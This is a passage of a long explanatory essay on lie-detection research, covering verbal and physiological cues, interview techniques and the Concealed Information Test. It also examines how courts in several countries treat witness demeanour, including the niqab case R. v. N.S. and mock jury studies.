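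More than 80% of the researchers answered that liars and truth tellers are equally likely to avert their eyes, and no other cue drew as much agreement. About 70% saw no difference in nervous behaviour, and about 70% thought that liars give fewer details. No answer got much more than half the votes on the other five cues, which were body movement, consistency, fluency, the delay before answering and whether the story makes sense.

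The 70% for nervous behaviour need not conflict with the meta-analysis, in which liars did appear more nervous. The survey had no option for "slightly more", so a researcher who knew the figure of 0.27 could reasonably have chosen "about the same". Some researchers may also have been thinking of behaviours such as fidgeting, for which the published differences are close to zero.

The organisers had invited 122 people, so more than half did not take part. They calculated that, for four of the five disputed cues, agreement would have stayed below 80% even if every missing researcher had chosen the most popular answer. They could not so easily check whether the search had favoured one camp. Two of their three search terms were names of methods for analysing the content of statements, which may have brought in more people who study what liars say than people who study faces.

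A vote like this is weak evidence about liars, because the researchers have all read the same famous meta-analysis and their agreement about averted eyes largely repeats its result. Their disagreements are more informative, particularly those about when cues get stronger. The researchers surveyed reached no consensus on whether any of four circumstances changes the difference between liars and truth tellers: mental effort, the wish to be believed, the stakes and time to prepare. Wherever at least half of them gave the same answer, they said the circumstance made no difference.

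They were also doubtful about leakage. Of the 47 who rated microexpressions as an explanation of cues, 35 said the explanation had little or no scientific support. They generally rated explanations based on emotion as less well supported than those based on thinking and self-presentation. Mental effort was rated highest, and only two researchers thought it had little or no support.

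## The view that hidden knowledge must be drawn out by questioning

An interviewer who frightens suspects frightens the innocent as well as the guilty. Making them think hard may be more useful, because the interviewer can choose questions that are harder for someone inventing a story than for someone remembering one. In *Reading Lies*, the 2019 review that called non-verbal cues faint and unreliable, Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag argue that lying may produce no clear cues by itself. They think interviewers have to ask questions in a way that makes liars and truth tellers respond differently.

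Proponents of this view expect liars and truth tellers to differ mainly in what they say. Both try to look honest. Truth tellers tend to assume that their honesty is obvious, and tell everything they can remember. Liars worry that an investigator will check their story, so they keep it short and simple.

Questioning can also make innocent people look deceptive. Akehurst and Vrij had a mock police officer fidget with his fingers in half of his interviews. Innocent and guilty suspects both fidgeted more in those interviews, and observers who watched the tapes thought both groups more deceptive. In another experiment, non-verbal cues to lying appeared when interviewers asked people to describe their activities in their own words, but not when interviewers made accusations. Questioning therefore helps detect lies only if it affects liars and truth tellers differently.

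### Adding mental load

Suppose the witness in the burglary case says that she was at home watching football and that her neighbour knocked at nine. The interviewer lets her finish, then asks her to describe the evening backwards, starting from when she went to bed. If she was at home, she can work back through her memories, but if she made the story up, she has to reverse it and keep it consistent with her first version while checking whether he believes her. He may also ask something she probably hasn't prepared for, such as where the neighbour stood. In theory, lying already takes up some of a liar's attention, so the extra work should make her account less detailed or more contradictory than an honest person's.

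Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) did a meta-analysis of studies on what they call the cognitive approach, which covers increasing interviewees' mental load, asking them unexpected questions and encouraging them to say more. Fourteen of the studies compared this approach directly with a standard interview.

| Correct judgements | Standard interview | Cognitive approach |
|---|---|---|
| Of lies | 47% | 67% |
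| Of truths | 57% | 67% |
| Of both together | 56% | 71% |

The rise from 47% to 67% doesn't show how much mental load adds to lie detection, because those two figures cover lies only and mix all three techniques. People often quote it as the effect of mental load, as Farley (2024) does in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Innovations in Nonverbal Deception Research*. The 71% is also higher than both figures above it, so the three averages can't all come from the same set of judgements.

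At face value, a verdict of "liar" after a cognitive interview has a likelihood ratio of about 2.0 (67/33), which raises a 10% suspicion of lying to 18%. After a standard interview, the ratio is 1.1 (47/43), and the suspicion rises only to 11%.

Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, objected that the meta-analysis mixed different kinds of outcome, benefited from abnormal comparison groups and used unreliable data. In some studies people judged the statements, and in others a statistical formula sorted them. Such a formula, like Matsumoto and Hwang's, may sort the same statements researchers used to build it, an advantage no interviewer has. When Levine and colleagues analysed the two kinds of study separately, the cognitive approach had a much smaller advantage than Vrij's team had claimed. Vrij, Blank and Fisher replied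 in the same journal that the re-analysis supported their main results.

Both sides could be right, since the advantage could be real but much smaller. But its size matters to a police force deciding whether to retrain officers, especially as honest witnesses also find it hard to tell a story backwards. Better evidence would come from experiments that test each technique separately and have people rather than formulas judge both kinds of interview.

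### Holding back the evidence

Police often have some evidence before they question a suspect, and they can choose when to mention it. Say they have found the witness's fingerprint on the inside of a window at the burgled house. If they tell her so at once, she can make up an explanation, perhaps that she helped the owner clean the windows last week. Granhag and Hartwig developed a method called the Strategic Use of Evidence, which changes the order:

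1. The interviewer asks for a full account and does not mention the fingerprint.
2. He asks whether she has ever been in the house or touched its windows, so that she gives any innocent explanation before she knows why it matters.
3. He reveals the fingerprint and asks her to explain it.

If police find a woman's fingerprint inside a burgled building, they can question her without mentioning it. If she had helped with the cleaning there, she has little reason to leave that out. If she is the burglar, she has to decide what to admit and what to deny without knowing what the police have found, and may well say that she has never been inside. The contradiction between her statement and the fingerprint is then the sign of lying, whether or not she sweats.

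In a version called Shift-of-Strategy, the interviewer reveals the evidence one piece at a time and watches whether the suspect changes her story to fit each piece. Granhag, interviewed for Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*, says an interviewer who sees such changes is on the way to catching a lie.

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested the original idea with Swedish police trainees in 2006. Trainees who had learned the method judged about 85% of mock suspects correctly, and untrained ones 56%. If the trained group were equally accurate with liars and truth tellers, their verdict of "liar" would raise the probability that a suspect was lying from 10% to 39%. However, the experimenters had made sure there was incriminating evidence, which a detective may not have.

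A contradiction can also have an innocent cause. The witness may have forgotten the windows, particularly if the police ask about them months later. Or she may have been in the house to see someone she isn't supposed to see, in which case she will deny being there just as a burglar would.

### Asking for detail that someone can check

An interviewer can also ask the witness to report everything, however trivial, and tell her that he intends to check it. To show her how much detail he wants, he may first play a recording of someone describing an unrelated event at length. An honest witness can then mention the neighbour, a phone call she made at half-time and the takeaway she paid for by card. A liar will look evasive if she leaves such details out and may get caught if she invents them.

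The simplest measure is the number of details in an account. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, quote a *d* of 0.55 from an earlier meta-analysis. A positive figure here means that truth tellers give more details, so it compares with the −0.30 in the 2003 table. The difference in their own data was smaller, between 0.28 and 0.45. Even with a *d* of 0.55 and the midway cut-off used earlier, an account with few details raises the probability of lying from 10% to only about 15%.

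Police officers have told Vrij's team that they can't use the number of details to judge honesty. Nobody can count details during an interview, and nobody knows how many an honest person should give, because some people talk more than others and some events offer more to describe. Jurors likewise don't know how much an honest person should sweat.

Vrij, Palena and colleagues therefore propose three features that are easier to notice:

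- **Complications**, which make a story less simple, such as missing a friend at first because he was waiting at another entrance. Truth tellers report more of them (*d* between 0.51 and 0.62).
- **Common knowledge details**, which anyone could supply, such as that people dressed up for an Oscars-themed party. Liars report more of them (between 0.40 and 0.46).
- **Self-handicapping strategies**, which are excuses for saying little, such as that a bungee jump was over too quickly to describe. Liars use more of them (between 0.37 and 0.50).

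Someone whose account has many complications and few excuses is more likely to be honest, while the reverse pattern suggests lying. An interviewer who looks for both features does not have to rely on a lack of detail as the sign of a lie. But the figures come from 18 or fewer samples per feature, all published by Vrij's team, and in every study people lied about a trip, a memorable event or a staged spy mission. The evidence would be stronger if another laboratory got the same results with lies about something closer to a crime.

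Bruno Verschuere and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people detect lies badly because they try to weigh too many cues at once. In nine studies, participants judged handwritten statements, transcripts, or videotaped or live interviews. They did no better than chance when they could use any cue, but consistently distinguished lies from truths when instructed to judge only by how detailed the account was. A rough judgement of detail therefore seems to be enough to beat chance, even without an agreed cut-off.

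Knowing which cues are valid does not seem to help people detect lies much by itself. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people whether liars show each of 17 verbal cues more or less often, then had them judge eight accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented. 35% correctly answered that liars give less detail, 37% thought they give more and 27% saw no difference. People with more correct beliefs rated true accounts as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but they were no better at recognising lies.

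Bogaard and colleagues' participants called 59% of the true accounts truthful, but also about 62% of the false ones, so as a group they could not tell true accounts from false. It made no difference whether they watched a video, heard the audio or read a transcript. This is compatible with Verschuere's result, because the researchers measured what people believed and did not tell them to rely on detail. The average participant was also right about only five or six of the 17 cues, so the study had few well-informed people to test.

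### Looking for recognition

Unlike these methods, which all depend on what the suspect says, the Concealed Information Test depends on what she recognises. Suppose the burglar stole a watch and the police have told nobody what was taken. An examiner attaches sensors to the suspect and asks whether the stolen item was a necklace, an earring, a watch, a brooch or a ring. She answers each time that she doesn't know. If she is innocent, she has no reason to react more to the watch than to the other items. If she stole it, she recognises it, and her breathing becomes shallower, her heart slows and she sweats slightly, which makes her skin conduct electricity better. Researchers have also adapted the test to language models.

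Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, attributes most of this to the orienting response, the body's reaction to something new or significant. But the slower heartbeat can last 15 seconds, while an ordinary orienting response lasts about five, so the effort to suppress a reaction may also play a part. The examiner does not need to know how nervous the suspect is, because a terrified innocent person should be about as terrified by the necklace as by the watch, and comparing reactions to the two cancels out that fear.

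The ordinary polygraph test uses similar sensors but a different comparison. The examiner asks the suspect directly about the crime ("Did you rob the shop last night?") and about her general honesty, such as whether she has ever taken something that wasn't hers. The examiner treats a stronger reaction to the question about the crime as a sign of lying. But an innocent suspect also knows which question could send her to prison and may react to it just as strongly, so the examiner can make the Othello error of mistaking fear for deceit. According to Ben-Shakhar, most researchers think the ordinary test has no scientific foundation, though American police prefer it.

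He suggests that examiners trust the ordinary test partly because of the feedback they get. They press for a confession when they already believe the suspect is guilty, so the confessions they obtain usually agree with the test. When innocent people fail and refuse to confess, the mistake rarely comes to light. The ordinary test is also easier to apply, because it suits any crime and needs no secret details. *What's on your mind?*, a 2014 review of memory detection, describes a choice between a test that examiners can use almost anywhere but that produces false alarms, and one that has fewer uses but lets them set the risk of false accusation in advance.

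### Setting the risk to the innocent

The examiner sets this risk by choosing the number of questions and options. With five options, an innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the true one. Suppose there are six questions and the examiner infers knowledge if the suspect reacts most to the true detail in at least four. An innocent person meets this standard by luck with a probability of

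$$\binom{6}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8)^2+\binom{6}{5}(0.2)^5(0.8)+(0.2)^6 = 0.017$$

or about 1.7%. The three terms are the chances of exactly four, five and six such reactions.

A stricter standard protects the innocent better but misses more of the guilty. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that a culprit reacts most to the true detail 70% of the time.

| Reactions needed, out of six | Innocent people flagged | Culprits flagged |
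|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 9.9% | 93% |
| 4 or more | 1.7% | 74% |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 42% |

The calculation assumes that a reaction to one question does not affect the others, and that an innocent person finds all the options equally striking. Examiners must choose the options carefully to satisfy the second assumption. *犯罪捜査におけるポリグラフ検査* (Osugi, 2024), a Japanese article on the polygraph in criminal investigations, gives the example of a question about a murder weapon. Even the killer may not know which weapon he used if the options are a dagger, a hunting knife and a tactical knife, but a hatchet will stand out to everybody if the other options are a butter knife and a paper knife.

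### Results in laboratories and police stations

The psychologist David Lykken published the first influential experiment in 1959. Measuring only skin conductance, he identified 88% of the people who had committed a mock crime and wrongly accused none of those who had not. Ben-Shakhar and Eitan Elaad later combined 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants and found an average *d* of 1.55 for skin conductance, and 2.1 in studies with mock crimes. These figures measure the difference between people who have the knowledge and people who don't, not between lies and truths. A meta-analysis in 2014 again found 1.55 for skin conductance, with 1.11 for breathing, 0.89 for heart rate and 1.89 for the P300, a brain wave that follows a significant stimulus. The P300 separated the two groups better than skin conductance did when the hidden facts were personal, such as a name, but not in mock crimes.

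*Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 4% from Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's data. That is a likelihood ratio of about 21, far higher than for any cue discussed so far. A positive result would raise the probability that someone knows the details of a crime from 10% to about 70%.

The test has done less well in police cases. Ben-Shakhar knew of only two published field studies, both based on Israeli police files. Their false-alarm rates were 2% and 5%, as low as in the laboratory, but the tests missed 42% of the guilty in one study and 20% in the other. The examiners used only about two questions per case and gave the test straight after an ordinary polygraph examination, when suspects' reactions may already have weakened. With two questions, the assumed culprit from the table would react most to both true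 details only 49% of the time, so a high miss rate is to be expected.

These studies also lacked good independent evidence of who was guilty. Researchers usually have to rely on confessions, and a suspect may confess because of the test. Ben-Shakhar thinks Japan would be the natural place for better field studies.

### Five thousand tests a year

Japanese police use the Concealed Information Test as their only polygraph test. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) reports that about 100 examiners handle some 5,000 cases a year. The suspect has to consent. The examiner first asks what she already knows about the crime and drops any question whose answer she has heard. He then gives a practice test in which she picks a playing card and he reads out the possible numbers. Before each question about the crime, he shows her the options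 and asks whether any of them worries her for a reason unrelated to the crime, since someone who bought a watch last week might react to the word "watch".

A real test usually has four to seven questions. The examiner reads out the options for each question 20 to 30 seconds apart, repeats the list three to five times in a different order each time, and judges the recordings by eye. In an experiment, 36 Japanese examiners judged recordings of 152 people without knowing who had committed a mock crime. They left a fifth of the cases undecided. In the rest, they correctly identified 86.4% of those who had committed the mock crime and cleared 94.5% of those who had not.

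Laboratory researchers usually combine the results of all the questions into one verdict. Japanese examiners judge each question separately, so they can find out that a suspect knows when and where a theft happened but not where in the building the stolen item was, as might be true of someone who only drove the car. But separate verdicts protect innocent people less. Osugi puts the accuracy of a single question at 86% for people who know the answer and 95% for people who don't. If that is right and the questions are independent, someone who knows nothing has a 23% chance of seeming to recognise at least one detail in a test of five questions.

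Examiners also use the test to find out things the police don't know. If a woman is missing, they can read out the names of cities and see whether the suspect reacts to one. A false lead matters less in this searching version when detectives can check it. In a laboratory study of a mock terrorist plot, a P300 version identified 10 of the 12 people who knew the plans, with no false positives, but it identified only 21 of the 36 hidden details. When Ben-Shakhar wrote, no research had tested how accurate the searching version is as Japanese police use it.

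Japan's Supreme Court accepted polygraph results as evidence in 1968, but courts discuss only a few of the 5,000 cases each year. Matsuda and colleagues found that when courts do, lawyers and judges often ask whether the defendant could have reacted for another reason, such as a rumour, something an interrogator said or a lucky guess.

### What recognition leaves open

The courts are right to ask, because if a newspaper has reported that the burglar took a watch, the watch will stand out to innocent people too, and the 1.7% figure no longer applies. Some researchers tried to solve this by asking suspects what they did instead of what they knew ("Did you kill him with a knife?"). In one study this reduced false alarms among innocent people who had learned the details, but it still flagged half of them, and a later experiment found no benefit. It is safer not to ask about any detail that may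 have leaked.

Guilty people can escape detection in two ways. First, they may never have noticed a detail, or may have forgotten it by the time of the test. In experiments with a delay of one or two weeks, people forgot minor details, such as a picture on the wall, but still reacted to central ones, such as the weapon. Second, guilty people may fake reactions to the wrong options by biting their tongue or recalling something exciting, which an examiner can't see. In two studies, such mental tricks made skin conductance less useful but did not affect the breathing measure. In a brain-imaging version of the test, similar tricks cut accuracy from 100% to 33%.

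Even a correct result shows only that the suspect knows something about the burglary. She may have seen it through a window or heard about it from the burglar, so the police still have to find out how she knows.

Knowledge of a crime is even weaker evidence of involvement when the crime is still only planned. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* (2024), Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues told some of their 81 participants where a fictional terrorist attack would take place, then had everyone watch a dot move across a map. When the dot passed the target, the informed participants breathed less and their skin conductance rose, while the others showed no such reaction. Yet the informed participants were not planning an attack. A real suspect who reacted in the same way could be the attacker or a relative who had overheard the plan.

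## How courts use a witness's demeanour

Few of these techniques fit into a trial. In *Handle with care*, Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2022) see little scope for asking a witness to tell her story backwards or asking her surprise questions, because rules of evidence and procedure control how lawyers question her. Judges and jurors mostly hear her answer ordinary questions, and the law has long expected them to watch her as she answers.

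*Would you believe it?* (Leggatt, 2022) cites an exchange from the 1615 trial of Ann Turner as an accessory to murder. Turner objected to uncovering her face in court when she could cover it in church. Sir Edward Coke replied that God sees every secret but men do not, and that she should uncover it because "the countenance is often an index to the mind". The story comes from much later collections, so Coke may not have used those words. Leggatt, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks modern courts have reasoned much as Coke did and that research has proved them wrong.

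### Where the law relies on demeanour

Judges in several countries tell jurors to watch witnesses, or assume that they will. Under Scotland's standard directions in 2021, judges told jurors that they could consider witnesses' body language as well as what they said. Guidance for judges in England and Wales suggested warning jurors not to take so many notes that they miss a witness's manner. Model directions in Canada and the Australian state of Victoria added a warning that a witness's appearance can mislead. According to Chalmers and colleagues, such directions do not explain how to assess what jurors see, so a juror who thinks that liars avert their eyes may take the direction as permission to rely on that belief.

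Appeal courts have also been reluctant to overturn trial judges' findings because only the trial judge saw the witnesses' demeanour. In 1919 Lord Shaw wrote that a witness's hesitation, or even "the turns of an eyelid", could leave a judge with an impression that the printed page cannot reproduce. Lord Sumner added in 1927 that appeal judges who have not seen the witnesses are at a permanent disadvantage, and should not reverse the trial judge unless he has plainly failed to use his advantage or has misused it. If the judge in the burglary case believes the witness because she seemed sincere, an appeal court with only a transcript has little basis for overturning his finding, even if her manner misled him.

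A third use of demeanour is to help justify a defendant's right to confront witnesses. The US Constitution gives criminal defendants this right, and in *Mattox v. United States* (1895) the US Supreme Court explained that confrontation also lets jurors judge from a witness's demeanour whether to believe her. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the same court allowed a child to testify by closed-circuit television, partly because the judge, jury and defendant could still watch the child on a screen.

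### The case for watching witnesses

Defenders of demeanour evidence usually take a moderate view, and rarely claim that a judge can see guilt in a person's face. In a 2021 family case, the Court of Appeal in England held that when documents are unlikely to settle what happened, a judge may consider the impression a witness made as one factor among many, allowing for the pressure of giving evidence.

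The arithmetic of weak cues gives this view some support. A tense manner has a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, so it would hardly affect a strong case either way. But family and other civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, and if the rest of the evidence leaves the chance of a lie at exactly 50%, a tense manner raises it to 55%, which is enough to decide the case. A judge who broke ties this way would still be wrong about 45 times in 100. He would be wrong more often if he gave the witness's tension too much weight, and no court tells him how much it deserves.

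Judges also see far more of a witness than people in experiments do. In a New Zealand case about whether witnesses could wear burkas, the judge described witnesses whose manner changed abruptly under questioning, such as a calm speaker who starts to gabble or someone who has kept good eye contact but begins to look at his feet. A judge who has watched a witness all morning has some idea of how she normally behaves, which reduces the Brokaw hazard of mistaking a personal habit for a sign of lying.

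Leggatt answers that, in the research, longer observation has not made people more accurate. This only partly settles the matter, because a long interview in an experiment is presumably much shorter than a day in the witness box. A better objection to relying on longer observation is that a witness's manner usually changes when the questions turn hostile. If the burglary witness starts to sweat only when the lawyer mentions the fingerprint, she may be afraid of not being believed, and watching her for longer does not rule that out. Long experience on the bench also helps less than one would expect, because a judge seldom finds out whether the witnesses he believed were honest.

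Jurors have other advantages over people in a laboratory. They know whether a witness has a reason to lie, they can compare her account with other evidence, and they discuss it with each other. The legal scholar Max Minzner, cited by Chalmers and colleagues, argues that experiments push people towards relying on demeanour by giving them nothing else to go on. He may well be right, but this is a defence of jurors' judgement in general and gives no reason to think that what they infer from watching faces is reliable.

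Live questioning would be worth keeping even if demeanour revealed nothing, because it can expose contradictions in a false story, though a transcript would show most of them too. A witness's expression may be more useful to the lawyer questioning her than to the jury. If she looks alarmed when asked about a window, the lawyer can ask more questions about it. If he has misread her, he wastes a few minutes, but a juror who treats the same look as proof of lying may convict an innocent person.

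### Judges who distrust it

Some judges doubted that demeanour shows whether a witness is truthful long before they had read any psychology. *Miss Demeanour and her concertina*, by suesspiciousminds, reprints a 1973 passage in which Mr Justice MacKenna doubted his ability to tell from a witness's manner or tone whether the witness was truthful. A hesitant witness might be choosing his words carefully or inventing them, and an emphatic one might be acting or might know that he was right. MacKenna said that he relied on manner and tone as little as he could.

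Lord Bingham, later the senior law lord, quoted him in *The Judge as Juror*, a 1985 essay that English judges still cite. Bingham listed five ways to assess a witness's evidence. The first was whether it is consistent with what the parties agree on or what other evidence clearly shows. Demeanour came "last, and least of all", according to a 2020 judgment quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents*.

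Bingham was especially worried about judging people from other cultures. He imagined three foreign witnesses whom a lawyer accuses of dishonesty. One gets angry, another offers to swear on the lives of his children, and the third turns sullen. Bingham could not say what any of these reactions meant, and he did not think a judge's impression of the individual witness would solve the problem. He concluded that relying on demeanour usually means giving weight to "deviations from a norm when there is in truth no norm".

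Appellate courts in Australia and Canada have also cautioned against relying on demeanour. In *Fox v Percy* (2003), the trial judge had believed a horse rider who collided with a van, but skid marks showed that the van had been on its correct side of the road. The High Court of Australia agreed that the judge's finding could not stand. Three of its judges noted that research had cast doubt on anyone's ability to tell truth from falsehood by appearances, and encouraged judges to reason as far as possible from documents, established facts and the logic of events. In *R v Rhayel* (2015), the Ontario Court of Appeal warned that culture, stereotypes and the pressure of a courtroom affect demeanour, and that it is easy to mistake sincerity for truthfulness.

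Leggatt brought the research into English law in *SS (Sri Lanka) v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2018), an asylum case about delay. The Court of Appeal held that a delay of more than three months between hearing and decision does not by itself make the decision unsafe, though the tribunal hearing the appeal should then examine the findings with particular care. Delay would do more harm if judges needed to remember clearly how a witness looked and sounded, because notes record answers far better than manner.

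The asylum seeker's barrister argued that immigration judges see so many people of different nationalities that they become expert at reading them. Leggatt thought it would be arrogant for a judge to believe this. That belief assumes that liars of a given nationality, or liars in general, share some visible characteristic, and he knew of no evidence that they do. He accepted that a judge probably can't ignore a witness's manner altogether, but said that giving it significant weight risks prejudice. He thought the "only objective and reliable approach" is to compare the content of the testimony with other evidence and with known or probable facts.

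This is good advice where such evidence exists, but otherwise the judge has only the account itself, and the signs of lying in an account are weak too. Chalmers and colleagues point out that people often have fragmented memories of traumatic events, so a genuine victim may give the kind of vague or disordered account that a judge has learned to distrust.

*SS (Sri Lanka)* also changed the explanation for deference to trial judges. Leggatt said that appeal courts now generally defer because the trial judge has absorbed the detail of the evidence, because a second trial would be expensive, and because the parties expect the first one to count. These reasons hold even if a judge learns nothing from a witness's demeanour, but they are weaker when the appeal court can see that the judge's finding depended on it.

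Leggatt went further in his lecture four years later, telling family lawyers that people who judge honesty from demeanour are right only about 54% of the time, and that giving it any weight is therefore irrational. Taken literally, this is too strong for the same reason as Levine's claim that cues cannot help with a single statement. His 2018 position, that demeanour should not be given significant weight, is easier to defend, though the two rules may have much the same effect in a courtroom.

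Before the lecture, 85% of an audience of about 200 said that demeanour may offer important information about honesty. Judges were also divided. In July 2022, within days of each other, two family judges had to decide how a baby was injured and whether the father did it. One judge reminded herself of Bingham's essay and of *SS (Sri Lanka)*. The other appears to have given substantial weight to the father's manner and found him "wholly believable".

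A judge in Liverpool took the research seriously in a 2018 case. A father objected to his sister using a video link or a screen when she gave evidence that he had abused her in childhood, saying that both he and the court needed to see her demeanour. According to suesspiciousminds, the judge said that he would be very cautious about any witness's demeanour, and that the father should therefore be equally cautious about his sister's. He allowed the video link.

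### The witness in the niqab

Much can depend on a witness's demeanour, although the usual approach treats it as harmless background. In *R. v. N.S.* (2012), a Supreme Court of Canada case, a woman known as N.S. had accused her cousin and uncle of sexually assaulting her. She wanted to wear a niqab, a veil that covers the face except for the eyes, while testifying at the preliminary inquiry, the hearing that decides whether a case goes to trial. The accused men asked the judge to make her remove it.

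N.S. said that her religion required her to cover her face in front of men outside her close family. The judge learned that a woman had photographed her unveiled for her driving licence and that N.S. would unveil for a border check if necessary. He decided that her belief was "not that strong" and ordered her to take off the niqab. The Ontario courts heard the case twice more before it reached the Supreme Court.

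Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for four of the seven judges, rejected both a general ban and a general permission. She told judges to ask four questions:

1. Does the witness sincerely believe that she must wear the niqab? (The strength of her belief matters only later.)
2. Would wearing it create a serious risk to a fair trial?
3. Is there a way to respect both her religion and the defendant's right to a fair trial?
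4. If there isn't, would the benefits of making her remove it outweigh the harm?

The harm of requiring a witness to remove her niqab includes damage to her religious practice and the risk that other women who wear the niqab will stop reporting crimes. But where a defendant could go to prison, and the witness's evidence is central and her credibility vital, the risk of a wrongful conviction must weigh heavily. The court sent the case back to the original judge to apply the test. For a complainant such as N.S., whose word might be most of the evidence, the test tends to favour requiring removal.

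A compromise was also hard to find in N.S.'s case, because the men she had accused had a right to be in the room. In a 2006 English case, by contrast, a woman seeking an annulment agreed to unveil before a female judge. The only man present was her barrister, who hid behind an umbrella.

The second question depends on whether seeing a witness's face helps to judge her honesty. The majority had almost no evidence on this. Nobody had called an expert, and the only research in the record was an unpublished four-page review, which suggested that untrained people cannot accurately detect lies from the face. McLachlin relied instead on long-standing common law practice and on Canadian legislation. Children could testify from behind a screen, for example, but only if the accused could still see them. She accepted that the face might not be the most important factor in assessing a witness, but would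 not set it aside without "compelling evidence".

The legislation shows that lawmakers shared the assumption, not that it is true. Leggatt makes the same criticism of the long practice. The claim that seeing a face helps people detect lies is empirical, he says, so judges cannot establish it by pointing to earlier judges who believed it. McLachlin placed the burden of proof on those who doubted the assumption, while Leggatt would place it on a court that wants to restrict someone's religious freedom. Leggatt has the better argument, because the restriction is certain and the benefit is not.

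Leggatt adds that, if seeing the face were crucial, blind people could not serve as judges or jurors. He also cites a later experiment in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands, in which observers were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the women they judged wore niqabs. Other researchers criticised the study's methods, and Leggatt relies on it only to claim that a niqab does not make lies harder to detect. The experiment tested people who watch and then give a verdict, but McLachlin also thought that a cross-examiner might use a witness's expression to decide what to ask next. To test that, researchers would have to compare lawyers who can see a witness's face with lawyers who can't.

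Two other judges, LeBel and Rothstein, agreed that N.S. should lose but wanted a clear rule against niqabs at every stage of a criminal trial. They saw a trial as an act of communication with the public, and thought a veil prevents the witness from interacting fully with everyone else. This argument doesn't depend entirely on lie detection, so the research may not refute it. But their rule would make a witness unveil even when nobody disputes her evidence, which the majority thought unnecessary.

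Justice Abella dissented. She agreed that seeing the whole face makes demeanour easier to assess, but called demeanour only part of an imprecise way of measuring credibility. A niqab hides only some of a witness's demeanour. The court can still see her eyes and gestures and hear her voice and, above all, her answers. Courts also hear witnesses who speak through interpreters, or whose faces are partly paralysed by a stroke, without treating the trial as unfair. Abella would have required N.S. to remove her niqab only if her face was directly relevant, for example if her identity was in doubt.

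Abella also thought that the majority's concession on undisputed evidence would do little to help the women most affected. A defendant in a sexual assault case will almost always dispute the complainant's account, so a woman who wears a niqab would have to choose between her religious practice and reporting the crime. Even so, Abella accepted more of the traditional view than Leggatt does. All seven judges assumed that demeanour matters to credibility, but they disagreed about how much to sacrifice to see it better.

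*R. v. N.S.* influenced a London judge, Peter Murphy, the following year, in a case where the woman in the niqab was the defendant. He ruled that she could not give evidence while wearing it, because the jury's ability to see her was "crucial" to evaluating what she said. If she chose to keep it on, the jury would not hear her evidence at all.

### Asylum hearings

Demeanour can matter even more in an asylum case, because people who flee a country often bring few documents and no witnesses. The US REAL ID Act of 2005 allows an immigration judge to base a credibility finding on an applicant's "demeanor, candor, or responsiveness", as well as on the plausibility and consistency of the account. The judge must consider all the circumstances, but the Act contains no warning about how little demeanour reveals.

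British practice has moved away from relying on demeanour. The immigration rule on assessing an asylum seeker's account does not list demeanour as a factor, and in 2017 the tribunal that hears immigration appeals said that demeanour would rarely if ever matter. One man in that case had seemed uncomfortable throughout and had often needed questions repeated. The judges gave this little weight because he was speaking through an interpreter and that might have been his usual manner.

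The Upper Tribunal (2019) applied this approach to a Pakistani man who feared an honour killing if he returned home. The first judge had disbelieved him, partly because he struggled to explain why he had given his brother's telephone number to a woman when he knew that his family would object to the relationship. The judge added that the man "looked particularly awkward" as he answered. The government argued that this remark was not really a finding about demeanour and that the judge had also found the story implausible. The Upper Tribunal held that the remark was a finding about demeanour. It also said that the judge had assessed plausibility without considering the man's culture and had made other mistakes with the evidence. It ordered a new hearing before a different judge.

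The ruling also treats evasiveness as demeanour, which is less convincing, because a transcript shows as clearly as a video that a witness was asked the same question three times and never answered it. By contrast, nobody can check an awkward look afterwards.

British government guidance for officials who decide asylum claims said in 2023 that "a claimant's general demeanour must not be used to assess credibility". Evans Cameron, Rehaag and Friesen (2025), in *The Effect of an 'Appearance, Presentation and Demeanour' Instruction on Credibility*, point out that the word "general" qualifies an earlier version of the rule. An official could read it as allowing them to consider a particular reaction, such as a look of alarm at one question.

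### What 64 mock juries discussed

Jurors' use of demeanour is hard to study because British law forbids researchers to ask real jurors about their deliberations. Chalmers and colleagues instead analysed a study for the Scottish Government in which 863 people eligible for jury service sat on 64 mock juries. Half of the juries watched a film of a rape trial and half watched a film of an assault trial, each about an hour long, with actors playing the witnesses. The researchers then recorded the juries deliberating for up to 90 minutes.

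Every jury discussed what the witnesses had said, and 54 also discussed how they had said it. The table shows some of the topics that came up.

| Topic | Assault juries (of 32) | Rape juries (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Body language | 23 | 25 |
| Nervousness | 15 | 12 |
| How emotional a witness was | 3 | 24 |
| Level of detail | 18 | 21 |
| Agreement with other evidence | 19 | 31 |
| Motive to lie | 29 | 27 |

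A jury counted as having discussed a topic if one juror mentioned it once, although most topics came up more than once. Many jurors were confident that they could spot dishonesty from signs that research does not support. One doubted the man accused of rape because he "looked to the left quite a bit", and others distrusted witnesses who fidgeted or licked their lips. The judge in the film had told jurors to allow for nerves. Jurors occasionally reminded each other of this, but often nobody did.

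Jurors also drew opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. Every rape jury saw the same woman give the same evidence, with visible distress. Some jurors believed her because she was tearful, some thought a real victim would have been more upset, and others suspected her of acting, so they cannot all have been responding to a sign of truth. Hardly any jurors discussed whether the male assault victim in the other film was emotional enough.

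The study could not measure how often the jurors were wrong, because the witnesses were actors and there was no truth for their behaviour to reveal. The researchers also did not vary the witnesses' manner, so the study cannot show whether it changed any verdicts. The judge had told jurors that they could consider body language. Some of the 48 juries that discussed it would no doubt have done so without being told, but perhaps not all.

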